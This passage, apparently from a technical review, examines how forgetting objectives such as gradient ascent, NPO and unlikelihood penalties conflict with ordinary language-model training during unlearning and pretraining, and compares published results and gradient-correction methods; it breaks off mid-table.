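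"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" gives little direct evidence for the three conditions in a neural network. It tracks the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and increased. The combined condition on conflict and size held most of the time until the PCGrad learner began to solve the second task, and then held less often. These results fit the hypothesis, but the setting is very different from training a language model.

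Their measure of curvature is more useful here because it doesn't require the Hessian. It is twice the difference between the actual change in loss after a step and the change predicted from the gradient. Applied to the retain loss alone, it gives the table's measurement for unstable optimisation.

### Measuring conflict in a real run

Each batch gives a noisy estimate of a gradient. If the retain and forget batches are independent, the noise in the inner product of their gradients averages out over many batches. But noise still inflates the squared norms, because squared noise is always positive, so the measured cosines are too close to zero. If noise makes up 90% of both squared norms, a true cosine of -0.5 will be measured as -0.05. One remedy is to estimate each squared norm from the inner product of gradients from two independent batches of the same kind of text.

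Counting negative cosines is a weaker test, because two unrelated noisy gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) finds that 53.8% of the cosines between its report-writing and clinical tasks are negative, and treats this as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict. Roughly 700 independent measurements would be needed to put 53.8% two standard errors above half, and even then the average conflict could be tiny.

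The inner product for the whole network is the sum of the inner products for its layers, so the per-layer values show where the conflict arises. Cosines don't add up this way. A layer can have a strongly negative cosine but contribute almost nothing to the total because its gradients are small.

The inner product can also be split by token, but computing a separate gradient for every forget token would be slow. A faster way is to measure each token's forgetting loss before and after moving the parameters by εg_r, for some tiny ε. The change in loss, divided by ε, approximates the inner product of that token's gradient with the retain gradient g_r. Two forward passes cover every forget token in the batch.

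Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, which keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by roughly -η m/√v. The relevant quantity is then the inner product of g_r with the step Adam actually takes. A researcher can split this step between the two losses by keeping a separate m for each, but v depends on both.

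Because of v, a forgetting objective can slow ordinary learning without opposing it. For example, a parameter might have a steady retain gradient of 1 and a forgetting gradient that alternates between 3 and -3. The forgetting gradient averages zero, so its average inner product with the retain gradient is also zero. But it raises v from 1 to 10, so the parameter moves at less than a third of its normal speed. Gradient clipping has a similar effect. When a large forgetting gradient pushes the norm of the combined gradient over the clipping limit, clipping shrinks both gradients by the same factor.

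### Why a negative cosine can be harmless

At any minimum of R + wF, the combined gradient is zero, so the gradients of the two losses satisfy g_r = -w g_f. Unless both are zero, their cosine is exactly -1. The same is true of the losses on two ordinary subjects, such as chemistry and cookery, even if learning each subject had helped with the other throughout training. A strongly negative cosine near the end of a run may therefore only mean that the model has reached the best compromise between the two losses.

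*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) measured the percentage of gradient pairs with a negative cosine in each epoch, using models trained on several equally weighted tasks or domains. This percentage did not correlate well with the models' performance. Gradient cosines can help explain damage that another measurement has already found, but they are poor evidence of damage on their own.

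### What the unlearning experiments measured

*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia et al., 2025) tracked the cosine between forget and retain gradients while a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned a set of news articles. The cosine stayed mostly negative under NPO at four weights on the retain loss, and the pattern was similar under GradDiff at three. The paper plots the cosines but doesn't report averages, so the strength of the conflict is hard to compare with other work.

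They also measured normalised alignment, which is the inner product of one loss's gradient with the combined gradient, divided by the squared norm of that loss's gradient. For the retain loss at equal weights, this is 1 + ρ cos φ, the fraction of its progress that remains once the forgetting gradient is added. Under NPO, the combined step kept switching between favouring the forgetting objective and the retain loss. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found frequent switching early in unlearning in a film recommender built on a Llama 2 model of the same size.

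The switching is less alarming than it sounds, though both papers treat it as a defect of weighted sums. A small step down the combined gradient can't raise both losses at once, so under strong conflict the loss with the larger weighted gradient falls and the other rises. A finished model is also close to a minimum of its retain loss, where |g_r| is small, so dividing by |g_r|² makes the alignment swing widely even if the retain loss hardly changes.

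Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, use the "G-effect", the unnormalised inner product between the gradient of an unlearning objective and the gradient of the ordinary loss on some text. A negative value means harm on retain text and successful forgetting on forget text. They computed it at every step while training Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, which took about 60 steps.

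Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on forget text fell from about zero to -350,000, and the G-effect on retain text fell by a similar amount. The worst values came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the effect on forget text could exceed the damage to retain text. The G-effect was far larger in magnitude in the early layers than in the middle and late ones, which the paper interprets as damage to general knowledge.

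The peak is weaker evidence of conflict than its size suggests. For ascent, the G-effect on forget text is minus the squared norm of the forget gradient, so a value of -350,000 implies a norm of about 590. For the G-effect on retain text to reach the same size, the retain gradient must be at least as large as the forget gradient. By then the model was already doing badly on retain text, and the huge values were mostly a symptom of its collapse. The early steps are better evidence of how the collapse began.

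Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on a factor of 1/p in the ascent gradient, where p is the probability of the unwanted token. This factor passed 10^17 at around step 30. However, the gradient of p contains a factor of p that cancels it, much as with the supposed explosion of the unlikelihood loss. A better explanation is that ascent's gradient stays nearly constant while the network becomes more sensitive to each step. Their remedy, multiplying each token's loss by a power of p, still makes sense under this explanation because it shrinks the gradient as forgetting succeeds. With a term to preserve behaviour on retain text, the general performance score on TOFU was 0.644 under the weighted loss and zero under plain ascent, compared with 0.635 before unlearning.

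Small G-effects can accumulate over many steps. Applying NPO's weights token by token kept the effect on retain text close to zero. Yet in the benchmark run, a measure of how readily the model reproduced the retained answers fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while the general performance score stayed at 0.635. The G-effect also relies on a first-order approximation that ignores how curvature changes the gradients between steps. This approximation gets worse over longer runs, so researchers have to recompute the G-effect during training.

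### Damage depends on where one looks

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and questions about half of the people in them. They then had the models unlearn particular facts, using questions about other people as the retain set.

In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the retain questions never fell below 99%. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, question-answering accuracy fell by 25%, but the ability to complete their biographies fell by only 10%. Someone who checked only the retain set would have found no interference. A diagnosis should therefore use retain text that the model hasn't trained on, and measure ability as well as language modelling loss.

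### Retain conflict for a single token

The gradient measurements depend on the model's current parameters. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define conflict by the best outcome that any parameters could achieve. For a forget token i with forgetting loss F_i, the retain conflict is

κ_i = min over θ of [R(θ) - R* + F_i(θ) - F_min]

where R* is the lowest possible retain loss and F_min is the lowest possible forgetting loss. If some set of parameters achieves both minima, κ_i is zero. Otherwise, κ_i is the smallest total shortfall.

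Suppose a token follows some context 30% of the time in retain text and also follows it in forget text. If the forgetting objective is the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p), where p is the model's probability for the token, and both kinds of text are weighted equally, the combined loss is lowest at p = 0.15, which leaves a conflict of about 0.23 nats. If the token never follows that context in retain text, the model can set p to zero without raising either loss, so the conflict is zero.

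Yüce and colleagues use this to separate forget-specific tokens, such as names and dates, from structural tokens, such as "the" and punctuation. They assume that the model can suppress all the forget-specific tokens together while barely raising the retain loss, but that suppressing any one structural token clearly raises it. Under this assumption, they prove that minimising the combined loss over both the parameters and a choice of tokens picks only forget-specific tokens, as long as the number of tokens to pick is not set too high. The proof also requires a forgetting loss with a lower bound, which rules out plain gradient ascent.

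Computing κ exactly would require a full optimisation for every token. The practical method instead trains a simple linear scorer on the model's internal representations, alternating between updating the scorer and updating the model. On TOFU, the scorer ranked a forget-specific token above a structural one about 75% of the time, compared with 67% to 68% for the best alternatives and 50% for guessing.

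Another of their experiments helps to distinguish the effects of shared contexts from those of unstable optimisation. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model the correct label for every token, which should remove most of the conflict over structural words. They then compared plain ascent with a version whose gradient fades as the token becomes unlikely. Their score subtracts the percentage loss on retain questions from the percentage reduction on forget questions. Even with perfect labels, plain ascent scored only 39.5, while the fading version scored 86.2. Most of the difference came from forgetting, which was 47.4% for plain ascent and 90.2% for the fading version. Retain losses were 7.9% and 3.9% respectively. The researchers tuned each method to balance forgetting and retention, so ascent probably had to stop early to avoid damage.

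κ is useful for pretraining because it doesn't depend on where training starts. A token that conflicts with the retain loss in a trained model also conflicts in an untrained model of the same design. But κ doesn't show whether an optimiser would find the best compromise between the two losses, or how much it would disturb the model while searching for it.

### What should differ in pretraining

No published work appears to have measured the cosine between the gradients of a forgetting objective and the retain loss during pretraining. The nearest evidence is from *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which measured cosines between the gradients of ordinary losses on different kinds of text while training models from scratch. It used a 750-million-parameter model trained on six types of English text, including books, news and forums, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on six languages.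 The cosines started high and fell over time, but they stayed mostly positive for the English text and seldom dropped below -0.1 for the languages.

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary gradient on forget text, so it also reverses the sign of these cosines. If a forbidden domain behaves like Li and colleagues' domains, ascent should conflict most with the language modelling loss at the start of pretraining, when the model learns the same basic patterns of common words from all text, and less as it learns to treat subjects differently. MaxEnt's gradient starts near zero, so its conflict should appear only once the model starts to learn word frequencies.

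The effect of the early conflict depends on the weight w. Suppose the ascent and retain gradients are the same size and have a cosine of -0.8. If each loss is an average over its own text and the weights are equal, the retain loss falls at only 20% of its normal rate. If every token counts equally and forget text makes up 5% of the corpus, w is about 0.053 and the retain loss falls at 96% of its normal rate.

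Retain gradients should also be larger in early pretraining than in a finished model, because the model has much more left to learn. That lowers ρ for any forgetting loss whose gradient doesn't grow similarly, so the same cosine would reduce progress by a smaller fraction. On the other hand, Li and colleagues trained for 120,000 steps, about 2,000 times as many as Wang and colleagues used in their unlearning run. Over that many steps, small changes in a consistent direction can add up to a large one, while random disturbances largely average out.

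Conflict between the two losses may also be easier to avoid before the model's internal features have settled. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, show that training can be steered towards parameters where the two gradients align. They evaluate the forgetting loss after a trial step on the retain loss, which to first order rewards a larger inner product between the gradients. In image classifiers, this kept the cosine similarity between the gradients higher than training on the usual sum of losses did. Nobody seems to have tested whether such parameters are easier to reach when a language model is trained from scratch.

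Comparing gradients can also miss interference that prevents a feature from forming. If suppressing chemistry kept the model from ever learning a feature it needed for cookery, the gradients might never conflict, because the cookery loss can't act on a feature that doesn't exist.

### Control runs

A convincing experiment needs at least four runs with the same initial weights, the same retain text in the same order and the same learning rates.

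| Run | Model reads forget tokens | Loss on forget tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Next-token loss |
| Masked loss | Yes | None |
| Filtered data | No | None |
| Active penalty | Yes | Forgetting objective |

The most important comparison is between the active penalty and the masked loss. The model reads the same text in both runs, so any extra retain loss comes from the penalty. Comparing ordinary training with the masked loss shows how much learning to predict the forget text helps the model predict other text. Comparing masking with filtering shows the effect of having forget text in the context.

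Comparing the active penalty only with ordinary training would mix these effects together, which can be misleading. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on questions about retained material from books, the original model scored 66.9, a model trained without the forget set scored 74.5, and the original model scored 14.4 after GradDiff. The damage is 52.5 points relative to the original model but 60.1 relative to the model trained without the forget set. On news articles, the corresponding scores were 55.2, 55.0 and 22.9, so leaving out the forget set made almost no difference and nearly all the damage came from unlearning.

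Matching the tokens across runs takes some care. If 5 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 billion are forget text, filtering leaves 95 billion. Refilling the gap with new retain text keeps the amount of training the same, but the extra retain text gives the filtered run an advantage unrelated to interference. It's therefore best to run the filtered version both with and without the refill. Masking can also skew the comparison, because many training programs average the loss over only the unmasked tokens, so masking 5% of tokens raises the weight on each of the others by about 5%. Dividing the summed loss by the full number of tokens, masked ones included, in every run avoids this.

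A fifth run could separate conflict from instability by randomly flipping the sign of the forgetting gradient at each step. The gradient would keep its size and move the model along the same directions, but its updates would roughly cancel out over time. Any remaining damage would come mainly from curvature, clipping and Adam's rescaling. Starting all the runs from a shared checkpoint and training each for a few thousand steps would save compute, but runs this short would miss features that form late or never form. Each run also needs repeating with different random seeds, because the interference may be smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs.

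## What happened when penalties were applied during pretraining?

Four studies cover parts of this design. In the oldest, from 2019, Welleck and colleagues trained one language model with an unlikelihood penalty from the first step and another without it. The penalty targeted repetition rather than a forbidden subject, but they also measured its effect on ordinary language modelling.

Both models were 16-layer transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The penalty on earlier words reduced the share of duplicate four-word sequences in generated text from 44% to 28%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Test perplexity rose from 25.64 to 26.91. Perplexity is the exponential of the language modelling loss, so the loss rose by about 0.05 nats.

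Perplexity rose on the kind of text the model was meant to predict well, although Welleck and colleagues call the two perplexities similar, which is fair for their purpose. The rise probably occurred because the penalty and the language modelling loss applied in the same contexts. In human text, 49% of next words had already occurred in the preceding 128 words, so the penalty also lowered the probability of many words that could easily have come next.

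After the ordinary model had finished training, they tried a narrower penalty on it for 1,500 more updates. About half of these were ordinary training, and the other half penalised only words in phrases that the model itself had just repeated. Repetition fell further, to 14%, and perplexity ended at 25.42, slightly better than before. But this penalty was both later and narrower, so the comparison doesn't show which difference kept perplexity from getting worse.

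### Whole categories of text, from the first step

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, penalised whole categories of unwanted text. They trained models with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from random initialisation on 3.32 billion tokens, about the ideal amount for that size. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid personal data, and follow Python's official style guide. The code models trained on Python files from GitHub, and the others on general text from the Pile, a large public corpus.

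Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code. A classifier estimated toxicity, a detector looked for items such as phone numbers, addresses and names, and a style checker counted violations in code. When a sentence or line scored badly enough, the unlikelihood loss replaced the ordinary loss on all of its tokens.

For comparison, the researchers trained some models with the ordinary loss throughout and others on filtered documents. They also used conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trains normally on everything. The finished model generates text starting from the "good" marker. Conditional training isn't a forgetting objective, because the model also learns what follows the "bad" marker.

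The penalty's effects varied greatly by task. In the table, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the model is evaluated after fine-tuning on each one, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Task | Weight on the penalty | Unwanted output | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 1 | Large reduction | Very low LAMBADA accuracy; GLUE average of 68.8, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training |
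| Personal data | 1 | Slight reduction | Same LAMBADA accuracy as ordinary training; GLUE average of 72.9, compared with 72.1 |
| Code style | 0.01 | Slight reduction | Lowest HumanEval scores of any method |

Conditional training gave the least toxic text when there was no prompt, but the penalised model was by far the most robust to prompts meant to provoke toxic replies. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts over ten rounds, using successful prompts as examples for the next round. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to the most effective prompt had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the penalised model. A fixed set of difficult prompts gave a similar result. On personal data, however, the penalised model was the least robust.

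Part of the toxicity result may be due to the model being less capable in general, since a model that often can't finish a harmless passage may also fail to write a coherent insult. But the model didn't produce gibberish, and its output was about as varied as the ordinary model's, though slightly more repetitive.

The GLUE scores show that the penalty harmed more than the model's choice of words. The ordinary model scored 89.0 on judging the sentiment of film reviews, the filtered model 87.2 and the penalised model 81.9. A model with random initial weights scored 79.9 after the same kind of fine-tuning, so ordinary pretraining added 9.1 points, of which the penalised model kept only 2.0. It kept an average of 15.4 out of 18.7 points across all eight tasks, and lost a larger share on sentiment than on any other task. One would expect this if the penalty had stunted the features for emotional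 language, which the model needs for both toxic and harmless text.

### Why toxicity suffered and personal data did not

The settings in the appendix suggest one reason for the damage in the toxicity run. The threshold for penalising a sentence was 0.00078, apparently on the classifier's scale of toxicity probability. Text generated by the ordinary model had an average score of 0.0141, about 18 times as high. The run therefore probably penalised every word in many sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Korbak and colleagues chose thresholds and weights to minimise unwanted text and keep the model's predictions close to those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Choosing them by LAMBADA score might have led to a milder penalty.

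Broad labels can't be the whole explanation. The threshold for personal data was zero, which presumably means that a single detected item was enough to flag a sentence. The detector also counted names of people, places and organisations, so it must have flagged plenty of ordinary prose. The penalty had the same weight as the one for toxicity, yet the penalised model did slightly better than the ordinary one on GLUE. The penalty may have had little effect on the model, since it barely reduced the unwanted output either. It is unclear why.

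The code results are an exception to the pattern that weak suppression came with little damage. A penalty with a weight of only 0.01 slightly reduced style violations but still gave the worst HumanEval scores. The wanted and unwanted text overlap almost completely in code, since a line with a missing space is often correct, and the penalty makes every token in that line less likely.

Only filtering matched ordinary training on the code benchmark HumanEval, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Yet filtering had moved the model's predictions furthest from those of Codex, the larger code model used as the reference. Judged by that distance, filtering would have looked like the most harmful method on code, so a single measure of general ability can be misleading.

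The study has no run with a masked loss, so it is hard to isolate how much the penalty itself reduced performance. For toxicity, filtering lowered the GLUE average by 1.1 points and the penalty by 3.3, but the 2.2-point difference isn't purely the effect of the penalty, because filtering removed whole documents while the penalty applied to sentences, and the filtered model trained on its remaining documents more than once to use the same number of tokens. The reported error bars come from repeating the fine-tuning but not the pretraining.

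### Starting late

Starting a penalty after the model has acquired its general abilities might do less harm, but it might also suppress less. Korbak and colleagues have evidence mainly on suppression. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data and switched them to each of the other objectives for the rest.

Conditional training worked best when it ran from the beginning. On personal data, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 when conditional training covered the whole run, 0.0018 when it covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The fully conditional model also took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to reach the score that a model with late conditional training reached after one.

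Switching to conditional training put the late runs at a disadvantage. It added two new markers to the vocabulary, which noticeably worsened the model for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. It also restarted the learning rate schedule.

More importantly, conditional training penalises nothing, so these numbers aren't conclusive for a forgetting objective. The researchers found that objectives which suppressed unwanted text well tended to gain more from an early start. For toxicity, that would favour using the unlikelihood penalty from the beginning. But their LAMBADA and GLUE results cover only models trained with one objective throughout, so they don't show whether a late penalty would have avoided the damage that the full-length penalty did to the models' abilities.

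### A narrow penalty near the end of training

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested a much narrower penalty on a larger model. Their approach, SLUNG, has a masked version and an unlikelihood version. They trained an almost finished checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, for the last four billion tokens of its original schedule. They chose OLMo partly because the builders of its corpus, Dolma, had filtered out toxic text, so the model had seen little of it before the experiment.

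The researchers mixed about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter into this final stretch. A classifier then scored each sentence for toxicity. About 97 million tokens were in sentences scoring below 0.0001, which counted as not toxic, and 34 million were in sentences scoring above 0.99, which counted as definitely toxic. The remaining 81 million were labelled "possibly toxic". Each run was repeated three times, with different data orders and Reddit samples.

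The table gives perplexity on text that the models had not seen. Every model except the original trained normally on the non-toxic Reddit sentences.

| Run | Possibly toxic text | Definitely toxic text | Perplexity on Dolma | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Not given | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Absent | Absent | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 10.83 | 17.41 |
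| Masked loss | Masked | Masked | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Penalised | 10.83 | 17.91 |

The penalty did not measurably harm general language modelling, as the Dolma perplexities differ by 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.03. But on non-toxic Reddit text, the penalised model was clearly worse than every other model that had trained on Reddit. Compared with the original model, masking lowered the loss on this text by 0.091 nats, while training with the unlikelihood penalty lowered it by 0.047. Penalising 16% of the added tokens was therefore associated with losing about half of the improvement.

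These runs come close to the four controls that a convincing experiment needs, but the masked and penalised runs differ in more than the penalty. The masked run also ignored the possibly toxic sentences, whereas the penalised run learned from them. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two runs, since ordinary training on all the toxic text raised Reddit perplexity from 17.14 to 17.41. A run that masked only the definitely toxic text would probably land between those two values. If so, the penalty itself raised the loss on harmless Reddit text by between 0.03 and 0.04 nats.

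Wang and colleagues used different labels for the penalty and the mask because penalising the possibly toxic sentences as well made the model slightly worse. They attribute this to false positives, since that category begins at a score of 0.0001 and contains a lot of normal text. Masking the same sentences did no visible harm, and the masked model had the lowest Reddit perplexity of all. The paper gives no figure for the damage from the broader penalty, but this is the most direct evidence from pretraining that labelling errors do more harm under a penalty than under a masked loss.

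### Suppressed output without ignorance

Both versions of SLUNG produced less toxic text than the toxic baseline when completing 2,000 test prompts. They were also better at recognising toxicity, as measured by a linear classifier trained on each model's internal representations of online comments. SLUNG is meant to do both, so this counts as a success.

This result would be a failure for a forgetting objective, because the penalised model learned to represent the unwanted material better than a model trained on it normally. As with loss masking, the toxic sentences were still in the model's context. A developer who wanted the model to be ignorant of a subject would also have to keep the unwanted text out of its context, or act directly on its internal representations.

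Masking did better relative to unlikelihood training as the amount of toxic data increased. In shorter runs of one billion tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With more toxic text, the masked model kept getting better at recognising toxicity, and its toxic output rose only slightly. The unlikelihood model offered one of the best tradeoffs between recognition and toxic output only at the lower amounts. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between neighbouring amounts mean little.

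A separate experiment fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU's invented authors, with exact labels marking only the authors' names as risky. The aim was for the model to learn facts about the authors without saying their names. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% of answers contained a name and 28.2% were fully correct. The figures were 4.1% and 20.8% after masking, and 1.5% and 22.3% after unlikelihood.

Masking and the penalty both lost some accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the penalty lost no more than masking did. Names are easy to suppress without disturbing the rest of a sentence because "she" or "he" can usually replace them, and the models did make that substitution. Toxic sentences on Reddit can't be suppressed as cleanly. The penalty also had little room to improve on masking, which had already removed most of the names.

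### When the unwanted data is simply bad data

*CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent and random labels over a far longer run, in a protein language model, which treats amino acids as letters. The model had 120 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden letters in a sequence. It trained on ten yearly releases of a protein database, from 2015 to 2024, for 100,000 steps each. Training on each new release resumed from step 90,000 of the previous one, discarding the last 10,000 steps, so the final model had about 900,000 steps of continuous training.

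Each year, curators and automated checks remove millions of sequences from the database because they duplicate others or turn out not to code for a protein. The forget set for each year contained the sequences removed since the previous release. Each training step combined the ordinary loss on a batch from the current release with the forgetting objective on a batch from the forget set.

Neither gradient ascent nor random labels raised the final perplexity on a validation set of 10,000 well-established proteins. It was 6.357 with gradient ascent and 6.344 with random labels, compared with 6.468 for continued training without a forgetting objective, each with a standard error of about 0.043. At first sight, this suggests that forgetting bad sequences helps the model predict good ones.

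The other methods in the comparison cast doubt on that explanation. "Shrink and perturb", which scales down the model's weights and adds random noise at the start of each year, reached 6.331 without using the forget set. "Hare and tortoise", which periodically resets the model to an average of its recent weights, reached 6.381. If interventions unrelated to forgetting bring a similar benefit, the two forgetting objectives may have worked mainly by keeping the model adaptable.

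The penalty weights were also tiny. A search between 0 and 1 selected 0.015 for gradient ascent and 0.0018 for random labels. The search ranked candidates by validation loss, so it would have favoured the least disruptive weights whether or not the model forgot anything. The near-zero values are indirect evidence that larger weights did harm. The benchmark tests protein understanding, so its scores don't show how much the model forgot.

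Random labels are also less disruptive for proteins than for English. A uniform guess among 20 amino acids has a loss of 3.0 nats, only about 1.1 more than this model's loss on real proteins. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, about 8 more than OLMo's loss of about 2.8 on Reddit text. The same penalty weight could therefore disrupt a language model much more.

Gradient ascent eventually showed signs of damaging the models. Patil and colleagues tested the models on two more sets of tasks, PEER and DGEB, which measure how useful a model's internal representations are for predicting properties such as a protein's function or location. Gradient ascent's results dropped significantly on both after the 2022 release. Random labels did not show the same drop and had the best overall results on DGEB. A map of the models' representations also showed an unusual, rope-like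 arrangement under gradient ascent, while most other methods kept a similar overall structure.

Patil and colleagues suggest that the unusually large removal of sequences in 2022 disrupted gradient ascent. The problem may instead have built up slowly. The researchers had chosen the weight after trials of at most 200,000 steps, but the model had passed 600,000 by the time it reached the 2022 data. The problem did not show in the final perplexity, and gradient ascent was one of the two best methods on ProteinGym, which tests predictions about the effects of mutations.

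### How much depends on the labels

The language experiments suggest that a penalty does least harm when it falls only on tokens the model can do without. Penalising authors' names did no more harm than masking them. Penalising sentences that were almost certainly toxic raised the loss on similar harmless text, and extending the penalty to doubtful sentences made the model worse still. Korbak and colleagues used a very low threshold for toxicity and saw much broader damage.

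Work on finished models supports this. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the loss of general performance to penalising all tokens, including common words. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) compares penalties on whole sequences with penalties on only the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. On TOFU and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the selective penalties caused more forgetting and preserved more general ability. The advantage seemed to grow with model size, though the paper cautions that its models also differed in design and training data.

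Precision is harder to achieve across a pretraining corpus than in a curated forget set, because forbidden text is rare. Suppose that 1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens is forbidden, and that a classifier catches 95% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It flags 0.95 billion forbidden tokens and 0.99 billion harmless ones, so more than half of the penalty falls on harmless text. Masking the harmless tokens would remove 1% of the useful data, which would hardly affect a large run, but penalising them trains the model against text it should be learning from.

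A stricter threshold considerably reduces the share of penalised tokens that are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless text and still catches 80% of the forbidden text, that share is about 11%. The forbidden text it misses needs separate treatment, because the model would learn from it under the ordinary loss. One option is to penalise only text the classifier flags with high confidence and mask the doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues had the two labels needed for this, but they trained normally on the doubtful sentences in their unlikelihood run.

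### How far the damage spreads

Perfect labels would not remove all interference, because harmless text can still resemble forbidden text. In the SLUNG experiment, the damage appeared on Reddit but not on Dolma. Non-toxic Reddit comments share slang, tone and subjects with toxic ones, while most Dolma text does not. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the penalty moved the model away from the style of Reddit as a whole. If a developer penalised text about bioweapons, the equivalent damage would be to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, and a general benchmark might miss it.

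But damage doesn't always stay close to the forbidden domain. Korbak and colleagues' penalised toxicity model did very poorly on LAMBADA, whose passages are mostly unrelated to toxicity. Several differences from SLUNG could explain the wider damage. Their labels were broader, their model was about an eighth of the size, and they applied the penalty from the first step rather than near the end of training. No published comparison changes these one at a time. SLUNG also penalised less than 1% of the tokens in its final stretch of training, whereas the share in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity run was probably much larger, given the threshold.

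### What short and partial runs miss

SLUNG's experiment used four billion tokens, more than Korbak and colleagues used to train a whole model, but it came at the end of a much longer run. OLMo's training has 738 checkpoints, and the experiment covered only the part from checkpoint 737 to the end. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, that is about 0.14% of training. The learning rate is normally near its lowest at that stage, so each step changes the model little. Stable Dolma perplexity under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a penalty would affect language modelling if it competed with ordinary learning from the beginning.

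Wang and colleagues chose continued pretraining to save compute, but each run still took up to 36 hours on up to four A100 GPUs. They name training from scratch as the next step, because full control over the corpus would let researchers properly test whether a model can still be made to produce what it never learned to generate.

Korbak and colleagues trained from scratch, but at a scale where it is hard to tell a permanent loss of ability from a delay in learning. A small model may lack the capacity to treat toxic and harmless language separately, which a larger one might have. The small model might also have caught up on LAMBADA with more training. The tradeoff in *DETER* improved with model size, which gives some reason for optimism, although its method was different.

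In the protein experiment, by contrast, more training exposed a problem, because the drop came late. A developer who tuned the weight on a short pilot could pick a value that looks harmless but fails several hundred thousand steps later. Repeating the pilot at different weights might not reveal this, but regularly testing the model's capabilities during the main run might.

None of these four studies ran a relearning test on its penalised models. Korbak and colleagues' adversary could only write prompts, and Wang and colleagues' later instruction tuning used general instructions instead of toxic text. The toxicity model that gave almost no toxic replies might have started giving them again after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, in which case it would have lost general ability for very little benefit.

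## Can gradient correction or loss balancing remove the conflict?

The pretraining experiments added a penalty to ordinary training without checking whether the two gradients conflicted. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, have developed methods that correct conflicting gradients or rebalance the losses during training. The best of these can keep a forgetting objective from slowing ordinary learning, at least for one small step. They don't help when forget and retain text need different predictions in the same context. A well-chosen fixed weight also often works just as well.

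### How the methods combine two gradients

Suppose the retain gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the gradient of the forgetting objective is g_f = (-0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is -0.8. Each method combines them into a vector u, and training moves the parameters a small step against u. Retain progress is then the inner product of g_r and u, which is 1 when the model trains on retain text alone.

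The simplest choice is u = g_r + w g_f with a fixed weight w. At w = 1, u = (0.2, 0.6), which keeps 0.2 of the retain progress.

**Adaptive weights.** GradNorm, a method from 2018, changes the weights during training. If one loss has fallen less than the others relative to its starting value, GradNorm gives it a larger gradient. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, proposed normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which divides each gradient by its length before adding them:

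u = g_r/|g_r| + g_f/|g_f|

Neither gradient can then dominate, and a small enough step never makes either loss worse.

**Projection.** PCGrad, from Yu and colleagues, leaves the gradients alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient its component along the other one. For the forget gradient, the rule is

g_f' = g_f - (g_f·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

In this example, the projected forget gradient g_f' is (0, 0.6). Applying the same projection rule to the retain gradient gives (0.36, 0.48), and the sum of the two projected gradients keeps 0.36 of the retain progress. Projecting only the forget gradient gives a combined update of (1, 0.6), which keeps all of the retain progress.

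**Common descent.** The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Both losses then fall at the same rate, unless the shortest average is one of the original gradients. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAGrad, which stays closer to the plain average gradient, g_0. It uses the vector within a distance c|g_0| of g_0 that maximises the smaller of the two improvements. With c = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and a very large c gives MGDA.

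The table compares the methods on the example. Forgetting progress is the inner product of g_f and u. The last column repeats the calculation with g_f ten times as long.

| Method | Combined gradient | Retain progress | Forgetting progress | Retain progress with the longer g_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (w = 1) | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.20 | -7.00 |
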